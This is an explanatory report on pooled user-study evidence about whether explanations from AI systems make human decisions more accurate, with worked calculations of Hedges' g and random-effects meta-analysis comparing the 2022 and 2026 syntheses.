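# Do AI Explanations Make Human Decisions More Accurate? The Pooled Evidence from User Studies

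## The question and the experiments that address it

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI system's advice and is meant to tell the person making the decision why the system gave that advice. The best current estimate is that explanations make people's decisions slightly more accurate than advice alone does. When the weaker studies are excluded, the estimated gain is even smaller, and the data no longer rule out a gain of zero.

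The estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined the results of 27 articles. XAI stands for explainable AI, the field that builds such explanations. The comparison of advice with and without explanations included about 7,700 participants.

The question matters because people still make many decisions that an AI is good at. A doctor may see a prediction of which patients will soon be back in hospital, and a judge deciding on bail may see an estimate of whether the defendant will reoffend. Both are responsible for the outcome, so they need some way to tell good advice from bad. There may be other reasons to explain an AI's output, such as transparency and accountability, even if explanations don't change accuracy, but the experiments here measure accuracy.

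### What a participant does

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical experiment. The researchers paid 320 people five dollars each for a task that most finished within 20 minutes. Participants read the instructions in a browser, practised on six cases, and then completed 20 test cases. For half the participants, each case was a table describing a secondary-school student, with details such as study time, health and the parents' education. The AI's prediction, pass or fail, appeared next to the table. Some participants also saw a short paragraph arguing for the prediction, written by a large language model (GPT-4o) and displayed word by word, as in a chatbot. Participants clicked "pass" or "fail", rated their confidence from one to seven, and learned whether their answer was right.

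The students are real and their grades are on record, so the researchers can score every decision against a known answer. A participant's accuracy is the share of cases they got right. The other half of the participants did the same with census records, judging whether a person earned more than a set amount. The AI was right on about two thirds of the student cases and about three quarters of the census cases, so participants had plenty of wrong advice to catch.

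Most experiments are simpler than this one. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 cases, no practice, and no outcome feedback, so participants never learned the correct answer after a decision.

A complete experiment has three groups. The first group decides alone. The second, the advice-only condition, sees the AI's advice without an explanation. The third, the explanation condition, sees the same advice with an explanation. The added effect of explanations is decision accuracy in the explanation condition minus decision accuracy in the advice-only condition.

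*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that shows why studies need a group that gets AI advice without explanations. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether the fat content exceeded a threshold. They were right 46.5 percent of the time alone, 68 percent with the AI's advice, and 74 percent with advice and explanations. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit explanations with the whole 27.5-point gain, but 21.5 of those points came with the advice alone. The explanations added six points, which is still among the larger effects on record.

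Sometimes all three groups are about equally accurate. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants making parole decisions were right 60.2 percent of the time alone, 59.4 percent with advice and 59.8 percent with advice plus explanations. The explanations did narrow the gaps in accuracy by race and sex.

Many experiments lack one of the groups. Marusich and colleagues had no group that decided without AI. Lai and colleagues, who asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, had no advice-only group, so their results cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

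### The hope, and how it can fail

A person who always follows an AI will be exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, they have to follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, without knowing in advance which is the case. Explanations are supposed to help by letting the person see the AI's reasons, so that they trust the advice when the reasons make sense and reconsider it when they look odd.

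Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with beer reviews, among other material. A program labels each review positive or negative and highlights the words that counted most towards the label. Suppose it labels a review positive and highlights words only in the cheerful first sentence, but the review ends in complaints. A careful reader can see what the program missed and overrule it. But as Bansal and colleagues point out, a reader might easily stop at the highlighted sentence and overlook the negative ending, and would then accept the wrong label.

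A hypothetical example shows how the two tendencies can cancel out. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people follow 90 percent of its correct advice and 60 percent of its wrong advice. They get 67.5 cases right by following the AI and 10 by overruling it, for a total of 77.5. With explanations that make all advice more convincing, they follow 94 percent of the correct advice and 72 percent of the wrong advice. They then get 70.5 cases right by following and 7 by overruling, so the total is still 77.5 even though the explanations changed some decisions. To raise accuracy, explanations have to help people tell right advice from wrong, or at least add more correct agreement than wrong agreement.

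Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other's errors. Explanations often raised accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong, and the net change was minimal. The comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its advice, which becomes a problem later in this report. Five years later, Marusich and colleagues found the same pattern with explanations from a language model. People followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right, and were no more accurate overall.

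Explanations can also fail to help without making people more likely to follow the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7 percent both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8 to 62.0 percent. The explanations gave people no net help in spotting errors and did not persuade them to follow correct advice. Alufaisan and colleagues, who also found no benefit, suspected information overload. An explanation adds to the reading, and someone with 30 cases to get through may not find it useful.

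### Kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" covers several quite different displays.

Feature attribution shows which parts of the input pushed the AI towards its answer. It might highlight words, as in the beer reviews, or mark "education" and "age" as the entries that counted most in a table of facts about a person. Carton and colleagues highlighted passages in online comments that a program had judged for toxicity. Their participants labelled fewer harmless comments as toxic but missed more toxic ones. The researchers thought this might be because participants read the highlighted text and skimmed the rest.

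An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the data, such as meals that resemble the one in the photograph in the fat-content task. Participants in that task were better at catching the AI's errors with examples than with rules, but they preferred the rules and trusted them more.

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to differ for the AI to give a different answer. If the AI predicts that a student will fail, the explanation could be that it would have predicted a pass if the student had studied five more hours a week.

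A rule-based explanation states a condition that is enough for the AI's answer. Alufaisan and colleagues used rules known as anchors, which name a few facts about a case that keep the prediction the same even if the other facts change. For a census record, an anchor might be "has a doctorate and is married, therefore high income". Haag groups anchors with counterfactuals, which name changes that would flip the answer, reasoning that the two are logical opposites. Schemmer and colleagues describe anchors as rules.

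Researchers disagree about whether a displayed confidence score, such as "87 percent sure", counts as an explanation. Fügener and colleagues had people identify dog breeds in photographs. Participants were right 68.1 percent of the time alone, 79.9 percent with the AI's advice, and 80.1 percent when they also saw the AI's certainty. Schemmer and colleagues count confidence scores as explanations, so "advice only" always means a bare prediction. Haag allows confidence scores in the advice-only condition. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) record explanations and confidence as separate features of an experiment.

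Haag's choice fits the ordinary meaning of "explanation" better, since a confidence score shows how sure the AI is but not why. The choice also affects which experiments can be included. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, the comparison group in Bansal and colleagues' experiment received an explanation, because it saw the AI's confidence along with its advice. The experiment therefore has no advice-only condition and is excluded from Schemmer and colleagues' estimate of what explanations add.

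### Why pool the experiments

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on whether AI explanations make human decisions more accurate, sometimes within one article. Alufaisan and colleagues tested a type of explanation called anchors in two tasks, with 50 participants per group. In the income task, accuracy was 70 percent with AI advice only and 73 percent with advice and explanations. In the other task, where participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, accuracy was 63.9 percent with advice only and 60 percent with advice and explanations.

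Chance is part of the trouble, because some people are better at these tasks than others and a group of 50 may happen to contain more of them. Given how widely scores varied in the income task, a three-point advantage is compatible with anything from a true loss of about one point to a true gain of about seven. Small effects are much harder to distinguish from chance. Haag's estimate of the added effect is about a tenth of the typical spread in participants' scores, and an experiment would need close to two thousand people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Marusich and colleagues had 40 per group, which is normal for the field. A result of "no significant difference" from a single experiment therefore usually doesn't settle whether explanations help, and it would be a mistake to count each such result as a vote against them.

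A meta-analysis is a way around this. Researchers search the literature by a fixed procedure, keep every experiment that meets written criteria, convert the results to a common scale, and average them. They give more weight to more precise experiments, which are mostly the larger ones. The weighted average is called the pooled effect. Researchers report it with a confidence interval, the range of values for the average effect that are compatible with the data. If the interval runs from just below zero to somewhat above it, the average effect may be a small benefit or nothing. Even when the interval is narrow, individual experiments can lie far from the average.

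Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Alufaisan and colleagues' two tasks, so explanations may help in some settings and hurt in others. Pooling also lets researchers test whether results differ more than chance would produce and whether the differences go with some feature of the experiments. The drawback is that a single average combines experiments on insulin doses, beer reviews and bail decisions.

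The main syntheses, in order of first appearance, are these:

- 2022: Schemmer and colleagues compare the explanation condition with people deciding alone and with the advice-only condition, in nine articles.
- 2024: Vaccaro and colleagues compare people working with AI against people alone, and against the human or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate, in 106 experiments.
- 2024 and 2026: Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, a workshop paper on 14 articles, makes the same two comparisons as the 2022 synthesis; the 2026 journal version extends them to 27.
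- 2025, revised August 2026: Berger and colleagues re-analyze the 74 papers behind the 2024 synthesis of 106 experiments, comparing results with and without outcome feedback, and with and without explanations.
- October 2026: Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, 420 papers so far, and compare people working with AI against the same two baselines as in 2024.

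## Choosing the comparison and computing one effect

Researchers can get three different answers from a single experiment, depending on what they compare the explanation condition with. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested 102 people on photographs of 24 plates of food, with a simulated AI that gave the right answer for 75 percent of the plates. People who saw the AI's advice with explanations did 27.5 points better than people with no help, 6 points better than people who saw only the advice, and 1 point worse than the AI alone.

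All three differences are correct, but they answer different questions:

- **Against people deciding alone:** does it help to give people this system, advice and explanations together, if they would otherwise have nothing?
- **Against advice only:** if people are getting the advice anyway, do the explanations make their decisions more accurate?
- **Against the better-alone baseline** (the accuracy of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher): is it worth having a person and an AI decide together, or would one of them do better without the other?

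Only the comparison with people who get advice without explanations isolates the effect of the explanation. Both groups see the same advice on the same cases, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so only the explanation differs. The comparison with unaided people also includes the effect of the advice, and the comparison with the better-alone baseline also depends on the quality of the AI. In the meal experiment, the explanations seem to have helped, yet people would have done slightly better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Conversely, in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people with AI advice beat both the AI and unaided people, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further.

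### Explanations against no help at all

The largest effects in this literature come from comparisons with unaided people. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 33 such comparisons with 5,083 participants and found an effect of 0.59 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79). Haag (2026) found 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) in about 4,600 participants, and Haag's 2024 workshop paper found 0.48. A standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around their average. In these experiments it is often around 10 percentage points, so an effect of 0.5 is a gain of roughly five points. The agreement between the 2022 and 2026 figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because six of the seven articles behind the first are also among the ten behind the second.

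These figures mostly measure the value of getting advice from an AI, though they are often misread as evidence for explanations. When the same researchers compare advice with explanations to advice alone, the effect falls below 0.1.

Schemmer and colleagues warn against the mistake themselves, and say that the 0.59 shows a benefit of "some form of AI advice". But their abstract first reports "a statistically positive impact of XAI on users' performance", and the finding that explanations had no detectable effect beyond the advice comes two sentences later. The first finding is easily repeated without the second. Haag introduces the 2022 synthesis as "reporting an overall positive effect" without mentioning that the effect is relative to people working alone, though the discussion at the end of the article gives the comparison with advice only. Bansal and colleagues had already noticed the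 problem in individual studies. Research on medical diagnosis, data annotation and fake reviews seemed to confirm that explanations work, because people who had them outperformed people with no AI.

Five of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues tabulate have all three groups, so the total gain can be split into the part that came with the advice and the part that the explanations added. The figures are percentages of correct decisions, and the last row is a simple average.

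| Task | Alone | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Gain from advice | Added by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat content of meals | 46.5 | 68.0 | 74.0 | +21.5 | +6.0 |
| Dog breeds | 68.1 | 79.9 | 80.1 | +11.8 | +0.2 |
| Income | 64.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | +6.0 | +3.0 |
| Reoffending | 63.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| Toxic comments (three explanation formats averaged) | 54.4 | 52.5 | 52.3 | −1.9 | −0.2 |
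| Average | 59.3 | 66.9 | 67.9 | +7.5 | +1.0 |

Nearly nine tenths of the average gain came with the advice. Five experiments are too few for the exact ratio to be reliable, and the "explanation" in the dog-breed task was only a certainty score. Without that task, the average gains are 6.5 points from the advice and 1.2 from the explanations, a similar split.

The comparison with unaided people can also mislead when researchers split it into subgroups. Schemmer and colleagues found an effect of 0.72 for tasks with text and 0.01 for tasks with tables of facts, and concluded that explanations work better on text. They may be right, but these figures aren't enough to establish it. Some of the largest effects in the text group come from the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 60.4 percent of the time and people with advice and explanations between 70.5 and 74 percent. The AI was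 more accurate than any of these groups, so people may have improved just by copying its advice. To find out whether explanations help more with text, researchers would have to measure how accuracy changes when explanations are added to advice, and compare that change between text and tables.

### Hedges' g, step by step

A difference in percentage points is easy to understand but awkward to average across tasks. Six points is a lot in a task where nearly everyone scores between 65 and 75 percent, and not so much where scores run from 40 to 95. Meta-analysts therefore divide the difference by the spread of scores. The version that both syntheses use is Hedges' g:

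g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ and M₂ are the average accuracies of the two groups. S is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within each group and gives the larger group more weight:

S = √( [(n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

J is a correction for small samples, which would otherwise make effects look slightly too large:

J = 1 − 3 / (4 × (n₁ + n₂) − 9)

In the meal experiment, as Schemmer and colleagues tabulate it, the explanation condition had 65 people with an average of 74.0 percent and a standard deviation of 12.09. The advice-only condition had 19 people, an average of 68.0 and a standard deviation of 10.90. The calculation goes like this:

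1. Multiply each squared standard deviation by the group size minus one: 64 × 146.3 is about 9,360, and 18 × 118.7 is about 2,137.
2. Add the two and divide by 82, which gives 140.2. The square root is 11.84, the pooled standard deviation.
3. Divide the six-point difference by 11.84 to get 0.507.
4. Multiply by J, which is 0.991 for 84 people. The result is g = 0.50.

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means that the average person with explanations did better than about 69 percent of the people with advice only. The same calculation against the 18 people who had no help gives 27.5 / 11.80, or g = 2.31 after the correction. Under the same assumption, the average person with explanations did better than about 99 percent of the unaided group. This is the largest of the 33 effects in comparisons with unaided people, and most of it comes from advice that was right far more often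 than the participants were.

The effect of 0.50 is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 1.02, so by this calculation the result is just compatible with no benefit. Buçinca and colleagues reported the same six-point difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.02. The two results seem to differ because the original test treats every answer as a separate observation. It has 2,014 degrees of freedom, and 84 people answering 24 questions each gives 2,016 answers. But one person's answers tend to be correlated, since someone who knows a lot about food will get many of them right. A meta-analysis that counts people has far fewer observations and gets a wider interval. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and report the same main results, which is stronger evidence for the effect than the p-value.

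The standard deviations are a weak point in the calculation. Many articles don't report them, so Schemmer and colleagues often had to estimate them from graphs. Two of the researchers read the values separately and then discussed any differences. In the meal experiment, the original graph has error bars of one standard error, and the tabulated standard deviations exactly match bars of 1.5 and 2.5 points. Reading a graph to the nearest half point is reasonable, but the rounding can change the effect size. If the bar for the explanation condition were really 2 points long, its standard deviation would be 16.1 and g would drop from 0.50 to 0.39. Haag reused the 2022 summary statistics for overlapping articles that lacked an exact standard deviation, so such an error could appear in both syntheses.

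Dividing by the spread also means that g can be large when the gain in accuracy is ordinary. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people chose insulin doses for diabetes patients. Those who saw similar past cases were right 73 percent of the time, against 65 percent for those who saw advice only. That eight-point gain is only two points more than in the meal experiment, but g is 1.36 because the participants' scores were much closer together. The spread also depends partly on the length of the test. If someone has a 74 percent chance of getting each plate right, luck alone gives their score on 24 plates a standard deviation of about nine points. A longer test would reduce that variation, so the same six-point gain would produce a larger g.

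The insulin experiment had two explanation conditions (similar cases and rules) and one advice-only condition. Comparing each explanation condition with the full advice-only group would count the advice-only participants twice, so both syntheses divide the size of the shared group by the number of comparisons. The insulin experiment therefore enters the 2022 synthesis as two comparisons with eight advice-only participants in each. The smaller group size makes each effect less certain and reduces its weight in the average.

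Reviewers can even differ on which scores to enter into the formula. In the meal experiment, each person in the explanation condition saw similar meals as the explanation for half the plates and a list of recognised ingredients for the other half. Schemmer and colleagues use the combined score for both halves, while Haag uses only the score for the half with similar meals.

### Does a confidence score belong in the advice-only condition?

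Schemmer and colleagues treat a confidence score as an explanation, but Haag doesn't. This affects which experiments count towards the added effect of explanations, and which side of the comparison a group shown confidence scores belongs on.

Bansal and colleagues showed their comparison group the AI's confidence along with its prediction. Most AI models can produce a confidence score that rises and falls with their real chance of being right, and earlier research suggested that people decide better when they know how uncertain a prediction is. Bansal and colleagues wanted to test explanations against this score because an explanation that can't improve on a simple percentage is hard to justify. In their beer-review task, people were right 82 percent of the time alone, 89 percent with the prediction and its confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the words behind the prediction.

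The 2022 rule keeps the baseline uniform, but it removes Bansal and colleagues' experiments from the estimate of what explanations add. Those experiments still supply 14 of the 33 comparisons with unaided people. Three of those 14 are groups that saw a confidence score and no other explanation, so the 0.59 partly measures the effect of something many people wouldn't call an explanation.

The rule also puts two confidence-score groups on the explanation side of the comparison with advice only. One is from the dog-breed task, with an effect of 0.02, and the other is from an income task by Zhang and colleagues, with an effect of −0.03. Both pull the average towards zero, and the dog-breed experiment has more weight than any other comparison in that analysis. Recomputing the average from the published effects without these two groups raises it from 0.07 to about 0.11, with an interval from roughly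 −0.2 to 0.4, which is still compatible with no benefit.

Under Haag's rule, Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews qualify again, with the confidence group as the advice-only condition. Their law-school questions still don't qualify, because people wrote the explanations and Haag counts only explanations that an AI method generates. A mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival also has a baseline with confidence ratings. The dog-breed experiment is not among the 27 articles. Zhang and colleagues' income task had both kinds of baseline, and Haag used the bare prediction and left out the confidence group.

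So the baseline in the 2026 synthesis mixes predictions shown with and without confidence scores, which Haag lists as a limitation. If confidence scores help people, some explanations were compared with a stronger baseline than others, and the average understates what explanations add to a bare prediction. The understatement is probably small. The certainty score made almost no difference in the dog-breed task, and in the income task accuracy went from 70.0 to 69.8 percent, although the income task had only nine people per group. Haag doesn't report separate estimates for the two kinds of baseline, which would have tested this directly.

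### Which experiments qualify

Both syntheses accept only classification tasks, in which participants choose among fixed answers such as "pass" or "fail". They use accuracy as the outcome and require a between-subjects design, in which each condition has different participants.

The first two rules are practical because most experiments in this field use classification tasks, and a share of correct answers means the same thing in each of them. The between-subjects rule is there because people learn during a study. Someone who judges 24 meals with advice only and then 24 with explanations has already practiced on 24 meals when the explanations appear. Researchers can reverse the order for half the participants, but those people may carry what they learned from the explanations into the part without them.

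These rules and a few others exclude most of the literature. Haag found 235 articles that tested a relevant kind of explanation on people and measured how well they did a task, but included only 27 in the synthesis.

| Why Haag excluded the article | Articles |
|---|---|
| No group with advice only or without AI | 82 |
| The same people went through several conditions | 47 |
| No objective right-or-wrong decisions | 37 |
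| No explanation during the task itself | 19 |
| Participants had to predict what the AI would say | 15 |
| No standard deviation available | 8 |

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. Without a suitable comparison group, even a well-run experiment can't show what explanations add. There is also good evidence for leaving out tasks in which people predict the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues ran one with the same meals, and participants predicted the answer correctly 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. In the real task, when the AI's advice was wrong, people were right 63 percent of the time if it showed similar meals and 48 percent if it listed ingredients. The two tasks also gave opposite results on trust, with most people in the prediction task trusting the AI that showed similar meals more than the one that listed ingredients.

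Excluding the 47 articles in which people went through several conditions is a more serious loss. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability between people, which are a large part of the noise in a small experiment. This makes these designs useful when participants are scarce, as doctors usually are. The practice problem is real, but some of the excluded articles may contain more precise evidence than those that remain.

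The restriction to classification leaves out decisions where the answer is a number. In one house-price experiment that Bansal and colleagues describe, people's estimates were off by $331,000 on average when they worked alone and by $232,000 with an AI that provided explanations. The AI's own estimates were off by $200,000. Errors in dollars can't readily be averaged with rates of correct answers, so the two syntheses are of little use to someone who values houses or forecasts demand.

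Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so in the mushroom experiments calling a poisonous mushroom edible counts the same as rejecting an edible one. It also doesn't measure how long people took. Because the explanation has to be present during the task, the 27 articles can't show whether people who study explanations make better decisions later, without the AI.

Haag had to exclude only eight articles for missing standard deviations, after emails to the researchers went unanswered. Missing data limited the 2022 synthesis by Schemmer and colleagues much more. They say that many studies failed to report the spread of scores, particularly in the advice-only condition. This left them with 11 comparisons and 999 observations for the added effect of explanations, against 33 comparisons for the less informative question of whether explained advice is better than no help.

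## Pooled estimates of what explanations add

Schemmer and colleagues estimated the added effect of explanations at 0.07 standard deviations in 2022, and Haag estimated it at 0.09 in both the 2024 workshop paper and the 2026 journal article. These estimates are nearly the same, but the conclusions differ. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that there was "no effect", while Haag reported "no detectable effect" in 2024 and a statistically significant effect in 2026.

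| Synthesis | Articles | Added effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true average by chance. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

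### Where the experiments came from

Schemmer and colleagues searched one database, Scopus, for articles that combined terms for explainable AI with terms for experiments on people. By February 2022 they had 393 records. They screened these, followed citations backward and forward from the relevant ones, and ended up with 33 articles. Nine of these had complete data and met the inclusion rules described earlier.

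Only six of the nine articles have a usable advice-only condition, and the pooled estimate of 0.07 comes from those six. They contain seven experiments, some of which tested several explanations, so there are 11 comparisons, with 605 people who saw explanations and 394 who saw advice only.

Haag's 2026 search was much wider. Three databases returned 1,015 records, or 786 without duplicates. Haag and a research assistant screened these independently and discussed disagreements. They read 221 articles in full, and citation searches from the 67 most relevant led to another 223 articles. The final 27 articles describe 33 experiments. Here too, some experiments have no advice-only condition, and the others supply 68 comparisons with 7,706 participants.

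The workshop paper was an earlier stage of the same project. Haag ran its search in January 2023, found 420 records after removing duplicates, and included 14 papers with 16 experiments. The journal version roughly doubled the number of experiments, adding tasks such as diagnosing neurological disorders, identifying wild bees, spotting rotten strawberries, and predicting whether a product will sell more than 10,000 units. The estimate stayed at 0.09, but the interval narrowed by about a fifth, which moved its lower end from just below zero to just above it.

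A few of the small decisions Haag made in pooling the experiments are debatable. In one mushroom experiment, Haag averaged the scores for judging whether a mushroom was edible and for deciding whether to take it home. In Reingold and colleagues' experiment on fake hotel reviews, Haag describes the advice-only group as receiving "single-model predictions with explanations". If that description is right, the comparisons from this experiment are between two kinds of explanation, which would pull the average slightly towards zero. A handful of such cases among 68 can't change the result much.

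### Computing the average step by step

Schemmer and colleagues published the size, mean and standard deviation of every group, so anyone can reproduce their estimate.

The simplest way to pool experiments would be to assume that they all measure one true effect and differ only by chance. That is hard to believe of experiments on insulin doses and toxic comments, so both syntheses use a random-effects model. It allows each experiment to have its own true effect and estimates the average of those true effects. The formula in Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, training material from an organisation that sets standards for medical reviews, is:

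observed effect = μ + u + ε

Here μ is the average true effect, u is this experiment's true effect minus that average, and ε is the error from testing a limited number of people. The variance of u is called τ² (tau squared). If τ² is zero, all experiments share the same true effect. The calculation has five steps.

1. **Find the sampling variance of each comparison**, which is the variance of ε. It is roughly 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, plus a small term that grows with the size of the effect. The dog-breed experiment had 152 people in one group and 160 in the other, so its variance is 1/152 + 1/160 = 0.0128. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.11. The insulin comparison with similar past cases had 15 people and 8 people. Its variance is about 0.24 and its standard error 0.49.

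2. **Estimate τ².** Schemmer and colleagues used a standard method called DerSimonian-Laird. It first weights each comparison by w = 1/(sampling variance) and takes the weighted average, which here is 0.03. It then adds up the squared distances of the comparisons from that average, each multiplied by its weight. The total, called Q, is 23.24. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would be about 10, one less than the number of comparisons. Dividing the excess of 13.24 by a scaling factor, Σw − Σw²/Σw, which is about 180 here, gives τ² = 0.0737.

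3. **Compute the final weights**, using weight = 1/(sampling variance + τ²). The dog-breed experiment gets 1/(0.0128 + 0.0737) = 11.6. The insulin comparison gets 1/(0.24 + 0.0737) = 3.2.

4. **Take the weighted average.** Multiply each effect by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights.

5. **Compute the standard error of the average**, which is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average.

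| Comparison | Effect (g) | Standard error | Weight | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, rules | −0.55 | 0.20 | 8.7 | −4.8 |
| Income, feature attribution | −0.49 | 0.48 | 3.3 | −1.6 |
| Toxic comments, keywords | −0.09 | 0.22 | 8.1 | −0.7 |
| Income, confidence score | −0.03 | 0.47 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Toxic comments, all toxic passages | −0.02 | 0.22 | 8.1 | −0.2 |
| Toxic comments, most toxic passage | 0.01 | 0.22 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
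| Dog breeds, certainty score | 0.02 | 0.11 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Income, rules | 0.28 | 0.20 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| Fat content, examples and ingredients | 0.50 | 0.26 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Insulin dose, rules | 0.59 | 0.45 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Insulin dose, similar cases | 1.36 | 0.49 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Sum | | | 74 | 5.4 |

The pooled average is 5.4/74 = 0.07, with a standard error of 1/√74, or about 0.116. The confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.30, as Schemmer and colleagues report.

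Without the τ² term, the dog-breed experiment would make up more than a third of the average and have 19 times the weight of the insulin comparison with similar cases, rather than less than four times. The term limits the experiment's weight because even a huge experiment on dog breeds measures the effect only for dog breeds, however precisely. If true effects differ between tasks, including many tasks improves the estimate of their average more than including many people in one task.

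The drawback is that small experiments have more influence. According to the course notes *Meta-Analysis Methods for Evidence Synthesis*, this is useful when effects really vary but a problem when the small studies are biased. In the 2022 data, it raises the average from 0.03 to 0.07. The sum used to calculate that higher average is 5.4, and the two insulin comparisons, with fewer than 50 people between them, contribute 6.5 to it. Without them, the average would be slightly below zero.

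τ² is a variance, so it is in squared units and hard to picture. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend reporting its square root, τ, instead. Here τ is 0.27, so the true effects typically differ from the average by about 0.27, which is almost four times the average itself. This spread is why a prediction interval for a new experiment is so much wider than the confidence interval for the average.

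### Why similar estimates led to different conclusions

Whether an average is statistically significant depends on its size relative to its standard error. The 2022 estimate is 0.6 standard errors from zero and the 2026 estimate is 2.4. Almost all of that change is due to the standard error falling from 0.116 to about 0.038. Haag's analysis included six times as many comparisons, with an average of 113 people each instead of 91.

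The two syntheses also used different significance tests, but this doesn't explain their disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues used a z-test, which treats τ² as known exactly and tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few experiments. Haag used the Knapp-Hartung method, which usually gives wider intervals. Applying it to the 11 comparisons from 2022 widens their interval to roughly −0.22 to 0.37, which would make the older result even less conclusive.

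The 2022 analysis was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a small one, so it was a mistake to read its result as evidence that explanations do nothing. The interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.30, which would be a worthwhile benefit, and −0.15, a real harm. If the true average were 0.09, an analysis with a standard error of 0.116 would have only about a one-in-eight chance of producing a significant result. The true average would have to be about 0.33 for that chance to reach 80 percent.

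Schemmer and colleagues were more careful in the body of their article, where they report no significant difference "in our current sample of studies". Most readers of the abstract will only see "no effect". Haag later suggested that the 2022 result was not significant because the analysis included so few articles, and the calculation above supports that.

The 0.05 threshold is awkward for the result in Haag's workshop paper, which has a p-value of 0.074 and an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. Haag writes that one can reject the hypothesis of no effect, though "only at the trend level", and then concludes that there is no detectable effect. The second statement follows the usual convention, but neither describes the interval well, since most of it is positive and it is compatible with the estimate Haag published two years later.

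The significant 2026 result needs similar caution, because the lower end of its interval is only 0.01. The interval would reach zero if the standard error were about 20 percent larger, and the current standard error may be too small. The 68 comparisons come from at most 33 experiments, and comparisons from the same experiment share a task, an AI and an advice-only group. Haag splits that group so that nobody counts twice, but the test still treats the 68 results as independent. If results within an experiment tend to resemble each other, the interval is too narrow. The estimate also stops being significant when Haag removes the experiments with a high risk of bias.

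The two syntheses overlap here, as they do in the comparison with unaided people. Haag's collection includes five of the six articles behind the 2022 figure. It therefore makes sense to treat the syntheses as successive summaries of a growing body of evidence and to use the more recent one.

The larger sample lowered the upper end of the interval for the average benefit from 0.30 in 2022 to 0.16 in 2026. It is still hard to tell whether the average is exactly zero or slightly above it, but a large average benefit from the kinds of explanation in these experiments now looks very unlikely.

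### The size of the effect in percentage points

An effect of 0.09 standard deviations means little to someone deciding whether to build explanations into a system. The usual way to convert it, which the methodologist Guyatt teaches in workshops on medical evidence, is to multiply by a standard deviation in familiar units:

gain in percentage points = g × standard deviation of participants' accuracy

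If participants' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.6 points. That is nine more correct decisions per thousand, or about one extra correct answer for every four participants in an experiment with 30 cases per person.

The 10 points is an assumption, and the answer changes in proportion to it:

| Standard deviation of accuracy | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
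|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.45 points | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| 10 points | 0.9 points | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| 15 points | 1.35 points | 0.15 to 2.4 |

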